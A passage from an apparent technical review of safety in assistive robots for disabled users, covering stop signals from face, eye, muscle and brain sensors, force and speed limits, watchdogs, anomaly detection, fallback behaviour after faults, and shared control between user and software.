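The second experiment came closer to real use. The PR2 held a scratching tool beside the face, and four able-bodied people scraped nine pieces of masking tape off their skin by moving their heads against it. They contorted their faces and knocked the goggles, but caused no false stops. Each person then winced once, on request. The system detected two of the four winces and misclassified one, and the other was too small to pass the noise filter. The filter that kept out bumps may also have kept out weak winces. Nobody tested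 real winces of pain or fright, and provoking them would have been hard to justify ethically.

Grice and colleagues later built an adjustable version that fits over ordinary glasses, and suggested that cameras pointed at the eyes might work better than a mouse sensor. Other researchers have since tried new ways to read the face. *Hands-Free Human–Machine Interfaces Using Piezoelectric Sensors and Accelerometers for Simulated Wheelchair Control* (2025) describes a test of face and head sensors in which participants each gave 24 commands in a set sequence, after 20 minutes of training. Such a test measures how accurately people can give commands they expect to give, but an emergency stop has to work when the user is startled.

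### Eye movements

Eye movement often remains when a person can move little else, which makes it valuable for people with locked-in syndrome. A camera can estimate where the user is looking. Electrooculography (EOG) instead uses electrodes on the skin near the eyes to detect the electrical changes that eye movements and blinks produce.

Gaze is hard to use for commands because people also need their eyes to see, so they may select whatever they look at. Researchers call this the Midas touch problem. The usual remedy is dwell time, which means a glance counts only if it lasts long enough. Fischer-Janzen et al. (2025) propose this for their own design in *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms*. In a stop signal, a longer dwell time keeps the arm moving for longer before it stops.

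Gaze can easily trigger commands the user did not intend. *Eye-Tracking-Driven Control in Daily Task Assistance for Assistive Robotic Arms* (Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and Van Laerhoven, 2026) describes a newer system in which the user chooses a task by looking at a small picture attached to an object, such as a "drink" symbol on a cup. The arm's camera then finds the same object. In one test, the user faced away from the robot and looked at different objects, so the system should have sent no commands. It sent one in 45 of 95 cases, and in 61 of 98 when the researchers repeated the test without symbols on the robot's side. They have since made the matching rule stricter. The only participant was a member of the research team. Because gaze is the only input, the user also has to use their eyes both to watch the arm and to correct it.

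Blinks are easier to separate from looking. *An EEG-/EOG-Based Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface* (2019) reports that five people needed an average of 1.3 seconds to give a blink command to a wheelchair with a robotic arm. The system registered about 1.5 natural blinks a minute as commands, out of the 10 to 20 that people normally make, so it required users to confirm each command by raising their eyebrows. Confirmation makes sense for starting a movement, but it would slow down a stop. Even without it, a chair at walking pace rolls about 1.7 metres in the 1.3 seconds a blink command takes, and a fork moving at ten centimetres a second travels 13 centimetres.

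More deliberate patterns cause fewer false alarms. In *A Hybrid BCI Based on SSVEP and EOG for Robotic Arm Control* (2020), a triple blink served as the on-off switch and produced about one false activation every 100 minutes. After the system showed the user the command it had detected, the user could cancel it with a wink. *A Comprehensive Framework for Eye Tracking* (2025) describes a blink switch for wheelchairs that reached 99.5% accuracy in 1.3 seconds, but users had to time their blinks to a button on a screen, and a feeding arm could block their view of the button.

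### Muscle signals

Muscles produce small electrical signals when a person tries to move, sometimes even in a limb that looks completely paralysed. Electromyography (EMG) records these signals through electrodes on the skin. The home study mentioned above, *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, provides some of the most realistic evidence for any of the newer signals. For 12 days, a 39-year-old man with complete quadriplegia steered a Stretch robot around his home by attempting wrist movements, while a fabric sleeve with 128 electrodes on each forearm recorded his muscle signals.

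The software classified the signals in 80-millisecond windows and issued a command only when at least six of the last eleven readings agreed. This took about 240 to 440 milliseconds, far quicker than a blink command. Requiring this agreement also cut the false detection rate in cued tests from 4.2% to 0.1% on his left arm and from 8.3% to 0.5% on his right.

To keep the system at that standard, the researchers had to retrain the classifiers when a sleeve slipped or the contact with the skin changed, typically twice in a session of more than four hours. The right arm could not produce five gestures reliably, so they reduced its set to three. One day, after a night without sleep, the man appeared to miss several prompts. A person alone at home cannot yet rely on a stop signal that needs regular retraining by an engineer. The researchers did not rely on it either, and one of them stayed close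 enough to stop the robot.

### Brain signals

A brain signal could in principle serve as a stop signal for someone who cannot move at all. The common non-invasive method is electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The user imagines a movement, and software looks for the change in brain rhythms that goes with it.

*Real-Time Decoding of Movement Onset and Offset for Brain-Controlled Rehabilitation Exoskeleton* (Mitra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of a brain-controlled stop. Eight healthy adults wore a robotic arm exoskeleton. They imagined moving to start a reach, then imagined halting when their hand came near a target. The software analysed the latest second of EEG and stopped the arm once evidence of an intention to stop had stayed above a threshold for a quarter of a second. It detected 64.5% of stops.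 In about a fifth of attempts it reached no decision in time, and in most of the other failures it wrongly detected an intention to continue. The arm then carried on into a foam target.

Detected stops came about 3.4 seconds after the arm began to move, but that includes time participants spent waiting for the hand to approach the target, so it doesn't measure their reaction time. The hit rate may also be too high, because any stop the software detected during the reach counted as a hit, even if it came before the participant intended it. Mitra and colleagues later found a better way to correct for drift in EEG signals. It raised the software's score for distinguishing "stop" and "keep going" from 0.62 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They calculated this from recordings and have not yet tested the method live.

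Distraction is another weakness. In *Cognitive load gating system in motor imagery BCIs* (July 2026), the software could decode imagined movements better than chance in only one of 13 healthy people while they did a second task. Chewing, talking and watching traffic are all second tasks. Other people's voices may interfere too, since *Don't put words in my mouth* (2025) reports that hearing speech can falsely activate a brain-computer interface. *Experience of Virtual Help in a Simulated BCI Stroke Rehabilitation Serious Game* (2025) puts the detection rate for intended movements at roughly 70 to 90% and describes this as good enough for rehabilitation. A stop signal with that detection rate would miss roughly 10 to 30% of attempted stops.

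Some researchers have tried to remove the need for a deliberate signal. When people notice a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic response, called an error-related potential, within about half a second. A robot could detect this response and stop. *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials during the continuous control of a robot* (Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz, 2019) reports an experiment in which 15 people steered a robotic arm while the researchers interrupted their control at random moments. The software detected 70% of these errors and raised no false alarm in 86.8% of the error-free movements.

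The results were worse for the people who would need it. Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and colleagues (2020), in *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials*, repeated the experiment with eight people with spinal cord injuries. The rates fell to 46.9% and 71.9%, and four of the eight showed no clear error response. The researchers also excluded people on ventilators or with major spasms, so the rates for some likely users could be even lower. The movements without errors lasted about two seconds. If false alarms came at a steady rate, an arm that stopped at each one would complete a ten-second movement only about one time in five.

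*Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviewed 13 laboratory studies with robots and found average detection accuracies between 54% and 87.2%. One study examined an emergency stop for an industrial arm that crushed or dropped objects, but only analysed recordings afterwards. Mental workload and boredom both weakened the brain response. A person who spends hours beside a robot that nearly always works would find boredom hard to avoid.

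### Eye signals as a veto

Brain signals are most promising when something else, such as an eye signal, can stop the device. In 2014, *Enhancing brain-machine interface (BMI) control of a hand exoskeleton using electrooculography (EOG)* tested an exoskeleton that closes the hand, controlled either by EEG alone or by EEG and eye signals together. With EEG alone, the hand closed too far in about 46% of the periods when it should have stayed open. Adding eye signals cut this to about 10% and reduced the largest unintended movement from 62% of a full grip to 28%.

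The later study *Feasibility and safety of shared EEG/EOG and vision-guided autonomous whole-arm exoskeleton control* (2018) helps to explain the gain. Eye signals had a hit rate of 94.3% and a false-alarm rate of 5.7%, compared with 64.7% and 17.0% for brain signals. Eye commands also took 1.49 seconds to start a movement, compared with 2.75 seconds for brain commands. If only one of the two signals is used for stopping, it should be the eye signal.

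Researchers have since tested this arrangement with disabled users. Nann, Peekhaus and colleagues (2020), in *Feasibility and Safety of Bilateral Hybrid EEG/EOG Brain/Neural–Machine Interaction*, tried a two-handed version with eight healthy people and four people with tetraplegia, using exoskeletons simulated on a screen. In *The Berlin Bimanual Test for Tetraplegia (BeBiTT)* (2023), people with tetraplegia wore a real exoskeleton. It closed the hand when it detected their intention to grasp, and a sideways eye movement opened the hand or stopped it from closing by mistake. *Hybrid Brain/Neural Exoskeleton Enables Bimanual ADL Training in Routine Stroke Rehabilitation* (November 2025) brought a portable brain-and-eye system into two German rehabilitation centres. Its software processed the signals in under 100 milliseconds, so most of the remaining delay comes from producing a clear signal.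 Two papers from July 2026 apply similar methods to robot arms. *Eye-Movement-Assisted Time–Frequency EEG Decoding for Multimodal Robotic Arm Control* uses brain signals to steer and eye signals as the trigger. *NeuroCommitSSM* combines brain, muscle and eye signals to judge whether the user is ready for the arm to act. Its tests replayed recorded signals to a real arm, so they cannot show whether a user could interrupt a movement already under way.

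### The arithmetic of two signals

Since every signal fails sometimes, one remedy is to give the user two. Suppose each performs like the wince detector in the pooled data, detecting 81% of stops, with a 9% chance of a false alarm on each occasion that might cause one. If the two fail independently, both miss the same stop in 0.19 × 0.19, or about 3.6%, of cases, so a machine that stops for either signal detects about 96% of stops. But it also stops for a false alarm from either signal. The chance that neither gives one is 0.91 × 0.91, or about 83%, so the false-stop rate rises from 9% to about 17%.

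| Rule | Stops detected | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| One signal | 81% | 9% |
| Either of two signals | 96% | 17% |
| Both of two signals | 66% | 1% |
| At least two of three signals | 91% | 2% |

Requiring both signals nearly eliminates false stops but misses a third of real ones. That rule is better for starting a risky movement, such as bringing a fork to the mouth, than for stopping one. Requiring two signals out of three looks like the best compromise, but few people with very limited movement have three separate signals available, and the machine would have to wait for the second signal before stopping.

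Percentages alone don't show how often false stops would happen. If a user smiled or grimaced 20 times an hour, one detector would stop the robot about twice an hour, and two would stop it more than three times. Real emergencies should be far rarer, so nearly all stops would be false.

The 96% also holds only if the stop signals fail independently, which they often do not. A single spasm can pull the head away from a switch and the lips away from a straw. ALS can weaken the neck, the lips and the voice over the same months. Two electric switches may share one battery, and two classifiers may run on one laptop. A mouthful of food blocks both a spoken stop and a sip. The emergency itself can disable both signals, for example if a robot arm presses against the face, dislodging the goggles and covering the mouth.

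Even a modest overlap in failures removes much of the benefit of a second signal. If a spasm blocks both signals in 10% of emergencies, each must detect 90% of the remaining stops to reach 81% overall. Together they then detect 89% of all stops, compared with 96% if their failures were independent, so the second signal adds eight percentage points instead of fifteen. A good second signal therefore fails for different reasons than the first, even if it is less accurate. For someone who drives by sip-and-puff, a mechanical switch beside the knee, if they can move it, may add more than a second sensor near the mouth. A cut cable or a dead battery stops the machine if current flows through the stop switch until the user presses it. If current flows only during a press, the same fault disables the switch, and nobody may notice until they need it.

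A false stop can do harm, because a stopped machine is not always in a safe state. An arm may drop a hot drink in the user's lap when its motors lose power. A user who cannot restart the machine has to wait for help, possibly in an uncomfortable position. Grice and colleagues warned that too many false stops could make a system unacceptable to its users. A user who is tired of interruptions may ask a caregiver to switch the detector off, and it will then miss every real stop signal.

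One suggestion is a "soft stop", in which the robot responds safely without losing all power. Because a mistaken stop would delay users by only a few seconds, they could give the signal at the first sign of trouble, and designers could make the detector more sensitive.

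## Limits and fallback behaviour that need no command

Some protections work even when the user cannot give a stop signal. Designers can limit a machine's force, speed and range of motion, and program it to detect trouble and respond without a command. They have to choose that response carefully, because stopping at the wrong moment can leave the user in danger.

### Force, speed and reach

The gentlest robot arms give way on contact. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (Park, Hoshi and colleagues, 2019) describes a Georgia Tech feeding system built on a PR2, the same type of robot that Grice and colleagues stopped with a wince. Its arms can carry only 1.8 kg, and a push on them can turn their joints. The controller acts like a soft spring, so the further a joint lags behind its intended position, the harder the motor pushes.

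The stiffness of that spring determines how hard the arm presses on a face. Park and colleagues set it at 90 newton metres per radian for the arm's first joint. If a face stops the spoon 70 cm from that joint and 3.5 cm short of its target, the joint lags by 0.05 radians. The motor then exerts 4.5 newton metres, and the spoon presses with about 6.4 newtons, roughly the weight of 650 grams. If the spring were ten times as stiff, the spoon would press with about 64 newtons.

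Other arms stop when they measure too much force. DeVAR, the voice-controlled desktop robot, stopped when an obstruction pushed back with more than about 20 newtons, the weight of 2 kg, according to Grice and colleagues. On the Washington feeding robot, the limit depends on the movement. Nanavati and colleagues set it to abort at 1 newton when the fork approaches the face, at 4 newtons during most other movements, and at around 50 newtons while the fork spears food, because a fork has to press hard to enter a carrot. Safety therefore depends on the software correctly tracking the current stage, since an arm that applied the food limit at the face could press about fifty times harder than intended.

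A force limit only acts after contact, so designers also limit speed. The energy of a moving arm rises with the square of its speed, so cutting the speed to a tenth cuts the energy to a hundredth. A slower arm also travels less far before the software reacts.

Limits on reach can prevent contact altogether. DeVAR and the French MASTER robot could reach only a little of the space the user occupied. An early Care-O-bot, a mobile robot for older people, halted when it detected a magnetic strip around its permitted area. Grice and colleagues compare a small overlap between the robot's reach and the user's space to the fences around factory robots, and point out that it prevents most care tasks on the body. The overlap is also hard to limit on a mobile robot, whose reach moves with it. The Washington robot has to touch the user's mouth, so its software uses a more detailed map. When planning a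 route, the software treats a shell around the user and wheelchair as an obstacle, keeps the arm within tight virtual walls and rejects plans that would swing a joint too far.

Robots that put food inside the mouth need a limit that still works when the software fails. *An Adaptable, Safe, and Portable Robot-Assisted Feeding System* (Gordon, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) describes a silicone utensil in a holder with a deliberate weak point, which snaps if the force on the tip becomes too high. The weak point has never had to break during a feeding. Current research robots combine several of these measures. In *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026), a robot at Cornell University yields to contact while it transfers a bite and makes an emergency stop if the force passes a set limit. Even so, when the robot prepared food with sharp tools, the researchers did not use the version of their system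 without behavioural constraints.

### Where contact limits come from

Most published limits for contact between people and robots come from factory work. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification ISO published in 2016, covers robots that share a workspace with employees. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, the specification allows unintended contact only up to the onset of pain and lists limits for 29 places on the body.

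Some of those limits come from a single experiment. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, completed in 2014, describes how researchers pressed a probe against 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66 with steadily rising force and recorded when the pressure became painful. Two of the 29 sites show how much people differ:

| Site | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
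|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | 9 newtons | 15 newtons | 26 newtons |
| Pad of the index finger | 35 newtons | 58 newtons | 102 newtons |

Men and metalworkers had higher pain thresholds, and age made little difference. The probe caused only 16 bruises in 12,047 measurements, so healthy people feel pain well before they are seriously injured, which makes pain a cautious limit for them. But DGUV warns that the results "cannot readily be transferred to sick people".

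DeVAR's 20 newtons would have hurt more than half of these volunteers at the jaw. The Washington robot's 1 newton is a ninth of the force that hurt the most sensitive tenth, but a fork concentrates force on a small area. If one tine with a tip of one square millimetre carried the whole newton, the pressure would be 100 newtons per square centimetre. The median volunteer felt pain at the chewing muscle at a peak pressure of 66 newtons per square centimetre. The comparison is rough because the experiment's pressure limits apply only to a semi-sharp part that clamps the body, and a tine is sharper.

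The limits for the face are also the least complete. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, reported that most values in the specification were provisional. It has since refined some of them by clamping volunteers with a probe or striking them with a pendulum. Its 2019 slides state that impacts to the head and neck are "currently not allowed". That rule is reasonable for a factory, but it doesn't help someone design a robot that brings a fork to the mouth.

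Newer documents leave the same gap. The Robot Report, a trade publication, reports that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, absorbed material from the specification. The part of the standard that covers complete robot installations excludes healthcare, aids for physically impaired people, household products and lifting people (ISO, 2025). ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a draft report on contact with moving machine parts, covers the body only up to the shoulders. DIN's *Collaborative Safety* lists a new international standard on contact thresholds, on which work began in June 2025.

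### Bodies the limits do not fit

A limit based on pain relies on the person feeling pain and reacting to it. Someone with no feeling in their legs may not notice a robot arm pressing against a knee, so they give no stop signal and the contact continues. After paralysis, the leg bones also usually lose mineral and can break under loads that a healthy leg bears easily. The margin between pain and injury makes the limit cautious for a healthy worker, but for someone with paralysis that margin may be much smaller or absent.

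The probe pressed on each volunteer only briefly, but a pressure injury (a wound from prolonged pressure, often over a bone) can develop under a much lighter load that lasts for hours. A robot arm that keeps resting against the user's hip could stay within every force limit and still cause one. For these users, the robot therefore needs limits on both the force and the duration of contact.

The specification's contact limits also depend on people being able to move. It sets separate limits for clamping contact and for brief, or "transient", contact. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the difference is whether the person can evade the contact. In transient contact, the body part is free and "can recoil or retract", according to an extract published by Certifico. The limits for transient contact are higher because it ends quickly. But a paralysed arm on an armrest may stay where it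 is while a robot pushes it, even with free space all around. A designer should therefore apply the stricter clamping limits to every contact with a user who cannot pull away, and lower them further if a clinician finds reduced sensation or fragile bone.

### The watchdog

Limits on force and speed work only while the sensors and software behind them do. A watchdog checks that they still work. The Washington robot's version follows these steps:

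1. Sixty times a second, a small program checks that the force sensor and the stop button are connected and that nobody has pressed the button.
2. If every check passes, it sends an "all clear" message to the software that moves the arm.
3. If either device has lost its connection, the controllers shut down at once, as Gordon and colleagues describe.
4. If no "all clear" arrives for half a second, for whatever reason, the arm stops.

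Half a second is long enough for about 30 messages, so one lost message does not interrupt the meal. But a fork moving at ten centimetres a second could travel five centimetres in that time after the watchdog program crashes. During that half second, the user depends on the force limit, which the crash may also have disabled.

The design is safe because a missing "all clear" counts as danger. A pulled cable, a flat battery or a frozen program therefore has the same effect as pressing the button. The wince detector responds to lost messages with beeps and warnings, which are little use to someone who is alone and cannot reach the robot. The software that checks for the "all clear" should run on separate hardware from the watchdog, such as the arm's own controller, because one freeze can disable both if they share a computer.

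A watchdog can confirm that the stop button is connected, but not that the user can press it. One version of the Washington software kept the watchdog in its failed state until someone had clicked the button once. If the user makes that click in the position in which they will eat, the test also confirms that they can press the button from there. A proximity switch could stop the arm whenever the user's head has been out of range for too long, but it would also cause more false stops.

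### Detecting trouble during a task

The checks in a watchdog are deliberately simple. Nanavati and colleagues put them all in one place so that engineers have less safety-critical code to verify. But a fully connected robot can still aim at the wrong part of a face or push a spoon towards someone who is coughing. Catching such events requires a program that detects when a task is going differently from usual.

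Nobody can list everything that might go wrong, so developers often train these programs on runs that went well. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) gives the simple example of a robot reaching for a door handle. The software stores numerical descriptions of the camera images from normal runs. During a new run, it compares the current image with the closest stored match and reports an anomaly if the difference exceeds a threshold.

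In *A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-based Variational Autoencoder*, Park, Hoshi and Kemp (2017) applied a related idea to meals. Their detector read 17 signals: the sound level, three components of the force on the utensil, the torque in seven joints, and the three-dimensional positions of the spoon and the mouth. A neural network learned to compress these signals into three numbers and then reconstruct the signals from those numbers. It trained only on normal feedings, so it reconstructed familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly.

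Twenty times a second, the detector scored how improbable the real signals were, given the reconstruction. Even normal feedings produce high scores at some stages, so the researchers trained another model to predict the score expected at each stage. The detector raised an alarm when the actual score exceeded the expected score by a set margin, which the researchers could change to adjust the detector's sensitivity.

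The data came from 1,555 feedings with 24 able-bodied people. The researchers used 1,203 normal feedings only for initial training. They used the other 352, from eight people eating yogurt, for the test. In 160 of these, the participant, the researchers or the robot caused one of 12 kinds of staged trouble, such as a collision with the spoon, a blocked view of the face, a loud noise or a frozen robot. The researchers tested the detector on each person after training it on the other seven. It scored 0.871 out of 1, which means it ranks a random troubled feeding as more suspicious than a random normal one about 87% of the time. The best older method scored 0.81 with the same signals.

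That is useful but well short of what someone who is alone would need. Even a detector that gave a false alarm in only 5% of normal deliveries would give one or two in a 30-bite meal. The participants were aged 19 to 35 and were told to keep their upper bodies still. A user with tremor or a noisy ventilator would probably set off more false alarms. Training the detector on that user's meals should help, but if the recordings include spasms, the detector may learn to treat them as normal.

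When Park and colleagues tested their feeding robot with eight disabled people, they made its detector less sensitive, because false alarms would have interrupted the study and an experimenter stood ready to stop the robot. The trial therefore doesn't show how well the detector would protect someone eating alone. Gordon and colleagues made the opposite choice, preferring false alarms to missed spasms. Their robot adapts its movement when it detects a spasm, so a false alarm inconveniences the user only slightly, as with a soft stop.

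Newer detectors do better in some settings. *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (Grambow, Fenner and colleagues, 2025) reports scores above 0.96 on the same scale for failures in cabling and screwing. Screws vary far less than mouthfuls of food, so we can infer little from these scores about detecting failures during meals. *Multimodal Anomaly Detection for Human-Robot Interaction* (Ribeiro, Antypas and colleagues, 2026) found that video alone detected anomalies well and that adding data from the robot's internal sensors helped further.

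The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes how developers set alarm thresholds with conformal prediction. In the simplest version, they record the highest score in each of many normal runs and choose a threshold that, say, only 5% of those runs exceed. The false-alarm rate should stay near 5% as long as new runs resemble the recorded ones. Runs with a new user, or with the same user on a bad day, may differ too much. The survey concludes that detecting trouble early enough, with few false alarms, remains unsolved.

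An early alarm helps little if the robot then responds badly. *RESCUE* (2026) proposes testing the response directly in robots run by AI models that turn images and instructions into movements. The method returns the robot to the same state several times, tries different responses and compares how much harder each one makes the task to finish. For a feeding robot, the comparison would also need to count harm to the user, because injuring someone's mouth is much worse than abandoning a meal.

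### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

| Category | What happens | Effect on a robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | The arm locks, sags or falls, depending on its brakes and springs |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, then power goes off | The arm slows smoothly, then behaves as in category 0 |
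| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop and power stays on | The arm holds its position and can still move |

Category 0 relies least on software, so it is the best choice when the software has gone wrong. What happens to the user then depends on the robot's mechanics. Springs balance the weight of the PR2's arms, so the arms do not drop quickly when the robot loses power. Category 2 leaves more actions available, but a powered arm can still make a wrong movement.

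An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so it ends with the power off. EU machinery law still allows it to trigger a protective movement where necessary, and a designer can let the arm back away before the power goes off. The next four cases are worked examples of such movements. Each needs some part of the machine to keep working despite the fault.

### Four cases where halting is not safe

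Park and colleagues' feeding robot at Georgia Tech places the tip of the spoon about 4 cm inside the user's mouth. If its joints locked there, a user who cannot move their head would have a rigid spoon between their teeth, and a cough or spasm would push them against it. It is better to withdraw the spoon, as this robot does when it detects an anomaly or receives a stop command. It pauses, then returns to its starting position, keeping the spoon level so that the food does not spill.

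To withdraw, the arm needs motor power, working joint sensors and a limit on how hard it pulls. It can retrace the path it has just taken without the camera, so a false face detection need not stop the arm from withdrawing. If the user has bitten down, the arm should go slack and wait for the jaw to open. If the motors have lost power, only a mechanical protection such as the break-away holder still works. When that holder snaps, the silicone tip stays in the mouth, and a user who cannot spit it out needs someone to remove it.

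A hoist carries a person in a sling, for example from a bed to a wheelchair. If the power fails mid-lift, a brake that grips automatically prevents a fall but leaves the person hanging with their weight on the straps. They can't climb down, and the straps may press on skin they cannot feel. The hoist should lower them, but only onto something that can take their weight. Halfway between bed and chair, they may be above an armrest or the floor. An automated hoist could return to where the lift began, provided nobody has moved the bed.

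To return the user to bed after a fault, a hoist needs a backup battery, a working lifting mechanism, a way to travel back along the track and a load sensor that detects when the mattress has taken the weight. Many hoists have an emergency lowering control, but often a second person has to operate it. If the strap or the lifting mechanism is faulty, any movement could drop the user, so the hoist has to stay still and call for help using an alarm with its own power supply.

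When a powered wheelchair loses power, its brakes normally lock and someone has to release them by hand before anyone can push it, which is the wrong result in the middle of a road. If a sensor fails halfway across, the chair should usually clear the crossing and stop on the pavement. A road seven metres wide takes about 5.4 seconds to cross at 1.3 metres per second, and the chair could cover the remaining 3.5 metres in seven seconds at a cautious 0.5 metres per second. The time-out in latched driving is also a risk, because it could end a command while the chair is still in the road.

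Most powered chairs steer by turning their left and right wheels at different speeds, so to finish crossing a road they need both drive motors, working brakes, enough battery power and a way to keep a straight course. The chair also has to detect people and vehicles in front of it. If detection fails during the crossing, the chair may hit a pedestrian if it creeps forward, or a car may hit the user if it waits. It is better for the chair to check its motors, battery and sensors at the kerb, where it can safely stay put if any check fails. A stop signal from the user needs different treatment from a sensor fault, because the user may have seen a car that the sensors missed. The chair should halt at once, then move on when the user tells it to or when the alternative is to remain in traffic.

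**An exoskeleton holding someone upright.** If a leg exoskeleton loses power and its joints go limp, a wearer with paralysed legs collapses. After a free fall of 40 cm, the hips hit the ground or a seat at about 2.8 metres per second, fast enough to break fragile bones. Locked joints prevent that collapse, but the whole frame may topple, and a wearer who faints should not stay upright. The exoskeleton should sit the wearer down slowly if there is a seat behind them. If there is no seat, it should hold them up while they lean on a support or wait for a helper, and lower them to the floor if it can no longer keep them balanced.

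Lowering the wearer takes little energy, but something has to absorb the energy released, which is about 310 joules for an 80 kg person descending 40 cm. Motors can do this if they have power and working angle and balance sensors. Hydraulic dampers at the hips and knees could slow the descent without power, but could not guide the wearer onto the chair. The August 2024 draft of ISO's service robot standard has a clause on loss of power in wearable robots. Apart from a general introduction, the clause's only heading is inherently safe design, whereas most of the other hazards in that chapter also have headings for safeguards and instructions.

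In all four cases, the fallback movement is a safety function. If failing to withdraw could cause a serious injury, the withdrawal needs its own performance level, and engineers have to test it with parts of the machine deliberately disabled. They also need to decide in advance what the machine does if the best fallback is unavailable. For the spoon, the order might be to withdraw, then go slack, then rely on the weak point in the holder.

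### Starting again

A machine should stay stopped until someone deliberately restarts it. ISO's draft has a clause on restart interlocks, the controls that prevent an unplanned restart. When a watchdog's "all clear" signal returns, that signal may permit a restart but must not trigger one. Otherwise a loose cable could make a fork stop and lunge repeatedly in front of someone's face. Releasing the stop button should not restart the arm either, because the user's head may have slipped off it.

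On the Washington robot, the user decides what happens after a pause, either by choosing from several options in the app or by steering the arm directly. During the six campus meals that Nanavati and colleagues studied, users resolved 47 unplanned events themselves. Researchers stepped in 24 times, and nine of those interventions were in the software, such as restarting code. Five of the six meals needed at least one software intervention. A user at home without an engineer would have had to wait for one or go without the rest of the meal.

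Who should authorise a restart depends on why the machine stopped. After a false alarm or a pause for a cough, the user should be able to restart it through their own access method, with a confirmation step so that a spasm cannot trigger the restart. After an unexpected contact, a user with reduced sensation needs someone to check their skin before the machine restarts. If the force sensor or the stop button has failed, the robot should stay out of use until someone has repaired and tested it.

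A caregiver or remote operator may be able to see a hazard that the user cannot, so they should be able to keep the machine stopped, but they should not be able to restart it near the user's body without the user's agreement, except to release someone who is trapped or cannot respond. Letting only a caregiver restart the machine would be simpler, but the user would then have to wait for help after every false stop, and a wheelchair user could be left waiting outdoors in the rain.

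## Sharing control between the user and the AI

In normal operation, the user and the machine control the device together. A wheelchair driver pushes the joystick while software detects kerbs, or a diner picks a bite while software locates their mouth. How designers combine the user's commands with the software's determines whether the user can still correct the machine when it makes a mistake.

### Blending two commands

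The simplest form of shared control adds the two commands together in set proportions:

u = (1 − a) · (user command) + a · (machine command)

Here u is the movement the motors perform and a is the machine's share of control, from 0 (the user drives alone) to 1 (the machine drives alone). Blending smooths shaky input, so it looks attractive for people whose access methods are noisy.

Suppose a face detector mistakes a reflection for a mouth, and the software moves the fork towards it at 10 centimetres a second. The user sees the mistake and steers away at the same speed.

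| Machine's share (a) | Fork's movement if the user steers away | Fork's movement if the user sends no command |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 cm/s away | None |
| 0.25 | 5 cm/s away | 2.5 cm/s towards the face |
| 0.5 | None | 5 cm/s towards the face |
| 0.75 | 5 cm/s towards the face | 7.5 cm/s towards the face |
| 0.9 | 8 cm/s towards the face | 9 cm/s towards the face |
| 1 | 10 cm/s towards the face | 10 cm/s towards the face |

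When a is above 0.5, the fork keeps approaching however hard the user steers away. This threshold is lower for someone with a weaker access method. It drops to one third if a head tracker lets the user move the arm at only 5 centimetres a second.

As the right-hand column shows, a plain blend also takes away something less obvious, the user's ability to stop the machine by letting go, which hold-to-run control provides. The machine's share of the command keeps the arm moving, so a user who faints or loses contact with a switch unintentionally hands over control.

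A high a also makes small corrections harder. Suppose the software moves the fork back towards its target at 1 centimetre a second for each centimetre it is off, and the user pushes it sideways at 10 centimetres a second. The fork settles where the two balance, which is 10 centimetres from the target at a = 0.5 but only about 1 centimetre at a = 0.9. If the detector places the mouth 5 centimetres too high, a user pushing down at the same speed can bring the fork to their real mouth only if a is below two thirds.

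Designers can give the software more control as it becomes more certain of the user's goal. This helps when the software is unsure, but not when it is confident and wrong. *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving* (Loke, Goh and colleagues) also warns that blended control can deadlock or behave unpredictably when the software cannot tell what the user wants. However much control the software has, a stop signal should bypass the blending formula and set the output command to zero.

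### Filters and redirection on a wheelchair

A filter can only reduce the user's command. If the user sends no command, the machine doesn't move, so letting go of the control still stops it. If the filter fails to detect a kerb, the driver is no worse off than in a wheelchair without one, unless they have come to rely on the filter. Its typical error is blocking a safe movement.

LUCI, a commercial add-on for powered wheelchairs, divides the chair's surroundings into eight zones and uses radar, ultrasound and depth cameras to look for obstacles and drops. Ten times a second, it sets a maximum forward or backward speed and a maximum turning speed for each zone. If the driver asks for a higher speed, LUCI holds the chair to the maximum.

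Loke and colleagues built a third option, called REACT, on top of LUCI. It leaves the driver's command alone until LUCI would cut it heavily, then looks for a better direction:

1. It considers 21 directions, up to 60 degrees either side of where the driver is pointing.
2. It scores each one, adding up to 125 points for clear space and taking off up to about 52 for departing from the driver's direction.
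3. It sends the chair in the direction with the highest score, never faster than the driver asked.

If the way ahead is clear enough for only 20% of full speed, it scores 25 points. A completely clear path 60 degrees to the side scores 73, so the chair turns. Like a blend, REACT can therefore take the driver somewhere they did not point, but it cannot start the chair when the driver has let go.

The trial, published in 2026, involved four experienced wheelchair users. Two drove with a joystick, one by sip-and-puff and one with switches in a headrest. They were to attend five sessions in a working hospital, with therapy going on around them, and drive without help, with LUCI alone, and with LUCI plus REACT. The tasks included doorways, ramps, a lift, a van and parking beside a bed. The headrest driver completed only one driving visit because the study's chair could not meet his seating needs.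 The others had these numbers of safety incidents, which include collisions, drop-offs and emergency stops by the researchers:

| Driver | No assistance | LUCI | LUCI plus REACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65, ALS, joystick | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 64, complete neck injury, sip-and-puff | 16 | 9 | 3 |
| 29, cerebral palsy and impaired vision, joystick | 33 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 52 | 16 | 12 |

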